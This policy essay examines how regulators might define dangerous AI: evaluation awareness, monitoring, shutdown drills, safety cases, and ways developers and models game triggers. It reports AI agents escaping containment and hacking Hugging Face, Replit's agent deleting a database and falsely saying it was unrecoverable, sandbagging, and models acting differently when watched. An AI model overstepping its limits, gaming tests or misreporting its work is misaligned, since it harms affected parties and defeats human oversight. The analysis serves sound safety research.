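Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. With such a model, testers can't assume that tests resemble real use, and running more tests doesn't fix this. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, 3,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 300. If it recognises every test, they provide none, and the testers may not know which is true.

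Monitoring a model in real use would be the obvious way to fill the gap, but AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this is getting harder to do with frontier models.

OpenAI's approach is to start with a limited release, watch it closely, and pause or roll it back when something goes wrong. This is sensible for repairable mistakes but helps much less with irreversible harm, because the first failure may cause that harm and a rollback would not undo it.

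The hospitals can partly avoid this problem by making the effects of real work reversible for a while. For example, whenever the agent decides to delete a file, the system could move it to a holding area that the agent can't see and keep it there for 30 days. The agent is then doing its actual job, so there is no test for it to recognise. It makes 30,000 real decisions in a month, and if none of them is wrong, the upper bound on its error rate is one in 10,000. But somebody has to notice any errors within the 30 days. A surgeon will notice if a scan needed on Thursday is missing, but perhaps no one will ask for a scan from a patient's childhood until long after the 30 days are over.

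Delaying an action before it takes effect doesn't work for every irreversible act. A hospital can delay a deletion, but an agent that emails a patient's records to the wrong person has disclosed them as soon as the email arrives. Delaying every email by 30 days would make the agent useless.

### Testing the surroundings

Whether harm is reversible depends heavily on things outside the model, and those are much easier to test. To check permissions, an engineer can log in with the agent's account and try to delete a dummy file from each backup server. If every attempt fails, the agent can't delete the backups by mistake. The model takes no part in this test, so it doesn't matter how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. The hospitals can also repeat the check automatically every night, which would reveal whether a manager had quietly changed the permissions.

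Testing the systems around the model also reduces how much anyone has to prove about the model itself. Suppose 300 trials without an error show that the agent picks the wrong file at most 1 percent of the time, and 3,000 successful restorations show that the backup fails at most once in 1,000. If these failures are independent, at most one deletion in 100,000 causes a permanent loss. The confidence that both bounds hold is about 90 percent, compared with 95 percent for each one separately, but the hospitals needed only 3,300 tests. They would have needed about 300,000 to show the same thing by testing the agent alone.

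The failures are independent only if the agent can't alter the backups. If it can, one wrong guess may destroy both the original and the copy, so multiplying the failure probabilities no longer gives a valid estimate. A single broken drive can also ruin thousands of files at once, so the hospitals should occasionally restore a whole archive as well as random files.

Limiting an agent's permissions gives less assurance when the agent is a skilled hacker. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a weakness in the restrictions around it, where earlier models had given up. Engineers therefore need to test the restrictions against an attacker at least as capable as the agent. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems. If these models fail, a later one may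 still find a way out. Capability tests have the same weakness, and when the agent is a hacker, they are hard to separate from tests of the restrictions.

A hospital can also test whether its agent recognises irreversible actions. It could write 300 pairs of file-deletion tasks that differ only in whether the file has a backup. A careful agent should check for a backup, delete the file if there is one, and ask a human if there isn't. An agent that asks about every file would pass if the hospital counted only missed questions, so the hospital should count unnecessary questions too. The rule of three applies again because this is a test of behaviour.

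### How quickly can people stop it?

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a human began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the agent still took two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a much faster off switch, a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job in the company's research infrastructure. It works on the computers that run the models, so researchers don't need to build a stop function into each of their programs. The system is also designed well, because anything that takes it down also stops model output. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from stored permission checks, which take a moment to expire, and that OpenAI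 is trying to reduce it to zero.

People can check a figure like this by giving the order at random times and measuring the delay. They should test busy models, since an order that works only on an idle model would be of little use. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop a job. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't clear it within another 30 minutes. At that pace, the halt would account for about 1 percent of the total time. An agent that deletes 20 scans a second would delete 700 in 35 seconds and 72,000 in an hour.

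The hospitals can run a more complete drill by planting harmless but suspicious behaviour at three in the morning and measuring the time from the first wrong action to the last. If the slowest of many drills takes an hour, they could delay the agent's deletions by a day. This limits irreversible harm because the delay is much longer than the tested stopping time, so people can step in before a deletion is final.

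Copies of published weights need no drill, because the developer knows before the release that it can't stop them all.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments that must stand up to challenge and that cover a system only in a particular setting. A safety case for the hospital agent might start with the claim that it will not destroy records that the hospitals can't restore within three days for under $1 million. The argument could rest on four smaller claims:

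- The agent can't delete the backups, as nightly permission checks confirm.
- Staff can restore the archive in time, as timed drills confirm.
- Staff can stop the agent before a deletion becomes final.
- The agent rarely chooses the wrong file.

Writing the claims down is useful largely because critics can then challenge each one separately. If the hospitals have good evidence for the claims about backups and restoration, they can tolerate considerable doubt about the agent's judgement.

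Frontier developers have a harder problem, because they can't undo a model's effects on the outside world by restoring a backup. They also have to start assessing models earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before they were deployed, so an assessment just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore apply to training itself.

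According to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require a document covering how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. Developers must track whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert by a deadline, the run pauses automatically. A colleague must look for flaws in the document's argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also promises a plan for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered problem undermines the argument, and says it will publish its findings about serious incidents.

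These are good procedures, and outsiders with enough access could check most of them. An auditor can check that the dissenting report exists, or leave an alert unanswered to see whether the run pauses. But a veto only determines who may stop a run, and the leaders still have to judge how much risk is too much. An employee of the same company also writes the dissenting report, though board members and auditors are supposed to have access as well.

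The claims about the model itself remain largely unproved. The guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, but they don't establish how well those monitors would catch new kinds. OpenAI also treats monitorability, or how well people can detect harmful behaviour in a model, as a core part of its safety cases. But it expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). A safety case that works for this year's model could therefore fail for the next one, even if the company follows the same procedure.

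In November, OpenAI said that alignment, a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, was not yet enough on its own to prevent harm during research, so it relied on containment and monitoring. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model leaves containment and gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then has to rely more on alignment, the part of its safety argument with the weakest evidence. It requires tests of alignment and monitorability before this step, but these have the same limits as other tests of behaviour.

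OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. That description is fair, since the guidelines require a company to state its reasons before it takes a risk but don't supply the missing evidence.

### Which outcomes can people assess in advance?

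| Property | Can people assess it before deployment? | Best available evidence | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost of restoring known data | Yes | Timed restoration of a copy | Whether the surroundings will stay the same |
| Speed of halting the copies a developer controls | Yes | Repeated drills on busy models | How fast people will notice a subtle problem |
| Whether a developer can withdraw a release | Yes | Who will hold copies of the weights | Thefts |
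| Irreversible acts an agent has permission to take | Yes | Trying each one from the agent's account | Whether a skilled model can get around the permissions |
| Rate of irreversible mistakes | Partly | Real work with delayed effects | Anything much rarer than 3/n |
| Shutdown resistance | Partly | Trials with varied tasks and instructions | Behaviour with high stakes or no apparent observer |
| Escape from containment | Partly | Attacks by the strongest available models | Weaknesses that no attacker has found yet |
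| Gradual loss of human influence | Hardly at all | Practice runs without AI, once people depend on it | How institutions will change over the years |
| Permanent, worldwide loss of control | Not directly | Arguments built from the properties above | Nearly everything about its probability |

People can assess a model's surroundings better than the model itself, so a rule-writer can define danger by those surroundings. Applying the rule "No agent may irreversibly harm patients" requires predicting everything the agent might do. An inspector could more easily check a rule that no agent may have permission to delete records unless, in the past month, the hospital has restored them from a separate backup within three days. Such a rule works whichever model the hospital buys. For weapons knowledge, however, a capability test remains better evidence because the ability itself is the danger.

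## How would each definition classify real incidents?

Suppose a regulator had four rules in force during the past two years, each based on a different definition of danger:

- *Capability threshold*: a model reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level for hacking.
- *Damage limit*: one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the figures in California's SB 53.
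- *Loss-of-control criterion*: people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a system, even briefly.
- *Irreversibility criterion*: the people affected can't restore what they lost within 30 days for under $10 million.

The last two figures are arbitrary, but the criterion can't be applied without some limit like this. The regulator would have reached very different verdicts on three accidents and one deliberate release.

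### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced, when some of them left the test environment and broke into outside systems, most seriously Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The models were looking for the answers to their test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

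The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and collected login credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that they could have changed the company's private source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to the public, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

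Hugging Face made repairs fairly quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. By then the company had closed the security holes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, and it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The email company Paubox reports that about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure had to be rebuilt, but the disclosure doesn't include this figure. The models being tested stayed active inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to begin shutting down the tests.

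OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 as High for hacking, so a regulator using that threshold would have had a warning before the attack. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had also given good reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. When the benchmark OpenAI was using came out in May, the two best models had solved 157 and 120 of its 898 tasks.

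The Critical threshold is harder to apply, even with hindsight. A successful attack on a real company was not enough to settle whether the models responsible had crossed it. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several specialists who thought they had. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question. It first declared a model, Astra, Critical in September, but Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, according to Axios.

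The incident shows another problem with capability thresholds, because a capability test caused it. A regulator who requires such tests must also require developers to contain them. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, but a capability threshold would rate them the same in both settings.

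The damage fell far short of the limit. Neither company reported any deaths or estimated the cost of the damage, and a billion-dollar loss is implausible given that repairs took days. The regulator could have argued in June that such a loss was foreseeable, but it would have needed a forecast that OpenAI would surely have disputed.

The loss-of-control criterion would have given the earliest sign of actual trouble. OpenAI staff saw an agent using forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. But those who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating with each other, so nobody in a position to act realised that the criterion had been met. OpenAI now thinks some of the early signals should have led to a quicker response.

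The incident meets the broad definition of loss of control, because OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet and failed for weeks. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, since staff could stop the tests once they knew what was happening. Scientific American quotes the opposing view that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what it was asked to do, by cheating. That is a fair description of the motive, but it doesn't change the fact that OpenAI's restriction failed.

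The irreversibility definition would cover at most part of the harm in this incident. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and cancel the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the exposure of private data, because deleting a public copy does not remove any copies that strangers have already downloaded. This part of the harm may be permanent, though it seems to have been small, so a definition with a minimum size of harm would probably have excluded it.

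To enforce rules based on harm, a regulator also has to know who is responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it, or even whether the model was commercial or had published weights. OpenAI identified the source on 20 July. For those four days, the regulator would have known about the harm but not which developer had to act.

### The pause in September

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model escaped containment, this time causing almost no harm. The model was training on a search task and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The run took two and a half hours to stop because, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports, the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to end it by hand.

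OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) dates the announcement to 25 September. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). The model that got out will not go back into training, and OpenAI planned to start a new run.

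OpenAI said it paused because its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident proved this wrong. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences again to look for others.

None of the regulator's four rules describes that trigger exactly. The loss-of-control criterion comes closest, since for two and a half hours the model was somewhere its developer had tried to keep it from going, and the automatic off switch didn't work. Neither the damage limit nor the irreversibility criterion would have given the regulator a reason to act. No one reported any harm from the contact with the chatbot. However, a message can't be unsent, and the verdict would have been different if the model had passed on something secret.

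A capability threshold would not have helped on the day. OpenAI may well have rated this model as highly capable, but it didn't mention a new test score when it explained the pause. The model was no better at hacking on 20 September than the day before, but OpenAI had learned that its containment had a hole in it.

### The database that came back

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but after about nine days of work, it deleted his live database of business executives. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent said it was impossible.

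The agent was wrong, and the data was recovered. The news site LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's posts from 18 July, in which he first relayed the claim that every version of the database was gone and then wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Since both of Lemkin's posts are from the same day, the loss seems to have looked permanent for less than a day.

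The data was recoverable all along. Lemkin could have learned this from Replit's introductory guide, which, as The Stack points out, already stated that a rollback would reverse database changes. But for a while he believed the data was unrecoverable, because the system that had deleted it wrongly reported that it was.

This matters for any rule about irreversible harm, because wrongly believing that a loss is permanent can make it permanent. Suppose a service keeps old versions of a database for seven days. A customer who trusts the agent and gives up will lose the data on the eighth day, even though one click would have restored it on the first. A timed restoration drill protects against this as well as against missing backups, because people learn from the drill, rather than from the agent, whether data can be restored.

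A regulator who relied on published records could easily have made the same mistake as Lemkin. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that the changes could not be rolled back, then a few lines later reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups. Both descriptions probably come from the first version of the story.

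The incident therefore appeared at first to meet the irreversibility criterion, but it did not. It met the broad loss-of-control criterion but not the strict one. The damage was far less than $1 billion. Capability tests would have been irrelevant, as they were for the hospital agent that erased the archive. A limit on access would have prevented the accident, and Replit later introduced one by automatically separating the databases that customers experiment on from the live ones. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't make changes.

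### Publishing a model's weights

An act can be irreversible without anything going wrong, as when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used the model to investigate the July attack, which involved sorting through a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first tried commercial frontier models, but the safety filters blocked their requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running it locally also meant that they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

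Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.2 because it doesn't control other people's copies. Publication is therefore the only one of the four cases where the regulator could have known for certain in advance, without running any tests, how the irreversibility definition would classify it.

Whether that verdict should count against GLM-5.2 depends on the wording of the rule. A rule against irreversible *acts* would have applied to the model on the day of its release, but a rule against irreversible *harm* would not, at least on the evidence of this episode, in which the model helped the victim of an attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people who defend software. If a regulator had blocked the release, Hugging Face would have had to look for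 another model during the emergency.

The loss-of-control criterion is ambiguous here too, because someone controls each copy of GLM-5.2 but no one controls all of them. Z.ai can't shut down every copy, though Hugging Face could switch off its own at any time.

Of the two definitions, only a capability threshold distinguishes a published model that reads security logs from one that could teach novices to make a pathogen. Testers can also apply it before release. The distinction will matter more as open models improve. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon match those that broke into Hugging Face. Publishing an open model that capable would be as irreversible as publishing GLM-5.2, but much more dangerous.

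### Where the verdicts differ

| Case | Capability threshold | Damage limit | Loss of control (broad) | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | High: met before. Critical: disputed, even afterwards | Not met | Met about six weeks before the attack, but not recognised | Met for disclosed data, after the event; not for servers |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | Rating not given; no new test result behind the pause | Not met | Met during the event, for about two and a half hours | Not met, as far as anyone has reported |
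| Replit, July 2025 | Not relevant to the harm | Not met | Met during the event | Seemed met at first; not met once the data was back |
| Publication of GLM-5.2 | Testable before release | Not met | Met for the developer, foreseeably; not for users of each copy | Act: met, and known before. Harm: not met |

A regulator using only a damage limit would have missed everything in the table. That includes the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. A limit that high is defensible as a condition for banning a model, but it is nearly useless for noticing that something is going wrong.

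The capability threshold would have flagged the models in the Hugging Face case in time, but it would have missed the Replit case. It would also have left the regulator unaware of the failed containment in September.

The main advantage of the broad loss-of-control criterion is that it covers all three accidents. But it puts a deleted contact list in the same category as an intrusion that spread across another company's servers, so a regulator would need some measure of severity to decide which to investigate first. It also depends on the developer noticing an accident and passing the news on. In May, OpenAI's staff noticed, but the warning didn't get far enough.

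A regulator looking only for irreversible harm would have worried about Replit for a day without good reason and ignored the September escape. Ignoring the escape would have been the worse mistake, because an escape that happens to do no lasting damage is the least harmful warning a regulator could get about one that might.

These four cases are too few to show how often each definition gets the right answer. They were also chosen because they are well documented and differ from one another, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes one that nearly went unreported. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed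 this publicly. The damage was slight, so a law that required reports only above a damage limit would not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

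## How can each kind of trigger be gamed?

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out that statistical patterns in an economy tend to break down once a government uses them to steer it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put Goodhart's law in its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Triggers for AI are likely to have the same problem, because crossing one can delay a developer by months. A test score that was a good guide to danger may become a poor one once a release depends on it.

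Both developers and models can game a trigger. A developer can choose what to test, how to train and what to report, while a model can behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. An auditor may catch a dishonest developer by checking its records, but if a model has misled an honest developer, the records won't reveal it.

### Staying under a compute limit

The simplest way to avoid the EU's compute threshold is to stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer that had planned to use slightly more than 10²⁵ would lose almost nothing. However, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) argues that compute is fairly hard to game, because a developer that uses much less of it usually gets a worse model. A company at the frontier would have to give up its position to get under the limit, so mainly companies further back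 would be tempted.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways a developer could stay below a compute threshold. It could fine-tune an existing model, training it further on selected data. It could use an old model to help train a new one, which may cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, or enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 percent. It could also use less compute for training and more for inference, the computation a finished model uses to produce its answers. Pistillo and Villalobos don't accuse any developer of having used these methods to avoid the law.

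The EU has since closed some of these gaps. Guidelines from July 2025 require developers to count the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that when a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the larger model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total.

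The rule for companies that modify someone else's model is much looser. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore take a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and use almost 10²⁵ more to modify it, just under the EU's threshold, without becoming a provider. The Commission reasonably wanted to spare ordinary businesses that adapt models. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of the original compute, so a company could train away a model's refusals and stay far below the limit.

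The largest gap is inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging rules all ignore it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for inference. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an equally good answer from the undertrained model would cost $1 to $10. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but fairly cheap for someone who wants to do something dangerous a few times. A criminal who needed 500 good answers to break into a bank, for example, would pay at most $5,000.

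Regulators could set a separate limit for later stages of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one proposed international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. This would restrict heavy fine-tuning but not inference. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute in a project and suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of single models.

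To catch false reports, Erben and colleagues propose that developers estimate their compute twice, once from the chips they used and once from the size of the model and its data. Regulators would also investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, and protect whistleblowers. But a model may perform unusually well because its developer found a better method. It is also unclear whether the EU has the authority to demand records from the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

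Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Cloud companies and other vendors already sell the basic technology for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Making a model look less capable

A developer can make its model score low on a capability test without lying. The developer could set a short time limit, withhold a useful tool, or test a version that refuses most of the questions.

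OpenAI's framework rules out much of this by calling for thorough elicitation. But OpenAI promises to involve outside evaluators only "if we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and a company that had tested its model badly might see no need for them.

There is no public proof that a leading developer has weakened a dangerous-capability test on purpose. OpenAI did underestimate the model that broke into Hugging Face, but an honest mistake is enough to explain that. Developers also have some commercial incentive to report high scores, since a company that sells its model to security teams wants them to know how well the model finds flaws. No such incentive exists for weapons knowledge, which has few legitimate buyers.

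The best countermeasure is to give outside evaluators enough time and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. However, according to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That would prevent an outright bribe, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra can do this undetected when OpenAI tells it to. This is evidence that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it tends to. Even so, a low score from a model that can do this gives a regulator weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model that couldn't hide its abilities.

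OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The upper limit is a guess, and a very cautious one would put every strong model over the threshold. Testers can also compare the score with the model's ordinary work. If a model repairs difficult security flaws for customers every day but fails an easy hacking test, something is wrong with the test or the model. This comparison doesn't work for tests of pathogen-making, because few customers have a legitimate reason to ask for help with it.

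### Moving the threshold

A company can also change the definition when a model is close to meeting it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, just as Astra seemed to be reaching the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite came because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

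The evidence is against the natural suspicion that OpenAI rewrote its definition to avoid the stricter requirements. Two weeks later, it rated Astra as Critical under the old definition and accepted those requirements. OpenAI said it made the change because it needed a broader approach to monitoring, alignment and security, including during training. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It missed that deadline, which probably helped here, because nobody could accuse it of writing the new definition around Astra.

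Earlier changes are harder to judge. Anthropic dropped autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards in 2024, and OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. Both companies gave reasons, and neither had announced that a model had crossed the threshold it dropped. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, which had ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. This change was partly one of wording, because the old rating took safeguards into account.

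Moving a threshold can be legitimate. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's compute threshold to 10²⁶ because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

If a company publishes each change and the reason for it, outsiders can more easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve company frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. A stronger rule would hold each model to the definition in force when its training began, but this would also keep a bad definition in force, perhaps for a year.

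A company with a vague threshold can avoid acting on it without changing it. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, but a developer that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

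### Following a rival down

OpenAI's framework covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

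OpenAI's reason is that a rival's reckless release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. This is a fair point, because if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, another company's refusals prevent much less harm.

However, the clause sets no absolute minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 percent. Under the comparison alone, OpenAI could go down to 61 percent. A third company with a similar clause could do the same, and if the rival then dropped to 40 percent, both could follow. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival makes the world more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

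OpenAI has apparently not used the clause, and doing so would require a public announcement. The obvious countermeasure is a legal minimum that binds every company, whatever its rivals do. But the law may not bind a rival abroad, in which case the pressure that led OpenAI to write the clause would remain.

### Training a model to pass a behaviour test

Tests of propensity are easy to game because a developer can train a model on situations similar to those in the test. xAI's limit on dishonesty used a public test, so any developer could write 10,000 similar questions and reward honest answers to them. The model might become more honest in general, or it might learn to be honest only in situations like those in the test, such as when somebody asks it to write publicity for a company with an embarrassing secret, and its score would be the same either way. A developer may be able to game a shutdown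 test without any training. Clearer instructions were enough to make Gemini comply, and a developer could add them for the test and leave them out of the product.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest analogy. The company sold millions of them with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

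OpenAI's results for Astra show how a narrow test can mislead even if nobody cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the company's decoy targets, while Astra never did. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks from inside the company, Astra still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A regulator who saw only the decoy results would have thought the problem was solved. The two tests measure different things, and neither result suggests that OpenAI trained Astra on the decoy test.

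Unannounced tests in realistic settings are the best countermeasure. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. For AI, an inspector could replay a random sample of real tasks that the developer didn't choose, or order a working agent to stop at an unexpected moment. A secret test loses much of its value once developers have seen it, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. Evaluation awareness is a further problem, because a model may detect a test even when its developer had no warning.

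### Arguing about the outcome

No AI developer has yet had to defend itself under an outcome criterion that carries serious penalties, so the best evidence comes from older industries. The cases below are analogies, and AI companies may behave better or worse.

*Calling the harm reversible.* A hospital could report that its scans are recoverable because it pays for a backup service, even if nobody has ever restored anything from it. It could also point to an insurance policy, although money doesn't bring back a scan. American coal companies must guarantee that they can pay to restore the land they mine, but some states accepted a large company's own promise instead of a bond from a third party. Three of the biggest companies that had made such promises, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, which left the states unsure who would pay. Inspectors can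 check whether data is recoverable with a timed restoration drill, provided that they pick which files to restore. Harm to the outside world often can't be tested this way.

A developer could game a harm-based trigger by splitting the harm into separate incidents. SB 53's limits apply to a single incident. Suppose criminals use one model to attack four companies in four weeks and do $300 million of damage to each. The total is $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were four incidents, each far below the limit. A similar problem arose in Ireland, which once required environmental assessments for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in 1999, noting that no peat project had ever been assessed, even though industrial extraction was steadily destroying the bogs.

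A law can prevent splitting by adding up all the harm from one model, or from one flaw, over a year. But a model with 500 million users could be linked to 51 deaths a year through bad medical advice alone, about one per ten million users. The total would partly depend on how many people use the model, so the regulator would also need to look at the rate per user.

*Disputing the cause.* Almost any harm from AI has several causes. If the hospital agent erases the archive, the developer can blame the hospitals for granting deletion rights, and the hospitals can blame the developer for a model that guesses. General Motors fitted cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. For years, its staff treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety problem. The company at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, but the fund it later set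 up for victims accepted 124 claims for deaths. A regulator can counter such disputes by presuming that the model contributed to the harm unless the developer shows otherwise. Some developers will then be held responsible for harm they didn't cause, because proving that a model made no difference can be impossible.

Vague words cause similar disputes before any harm happens. A developer under a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft bill could admit that a risk was real but deny that it was "imminent".

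A duty to report known harm gives a company a reason not to look for it. In 2005, the chemical company DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims by the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had withheld evidence about PFOA, one of the "forever chemicals", including a 1981 finding that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. If DuPont had never done the blood tests behind that finding, it would not have had that result to report.

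AI developers have the same incentive. Before August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. The company said it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest, and nothing suggests that it was avoiding bad news. But a less careful company could skip monitoring, which is expensive, and truthfully report that it had seen no incidents.

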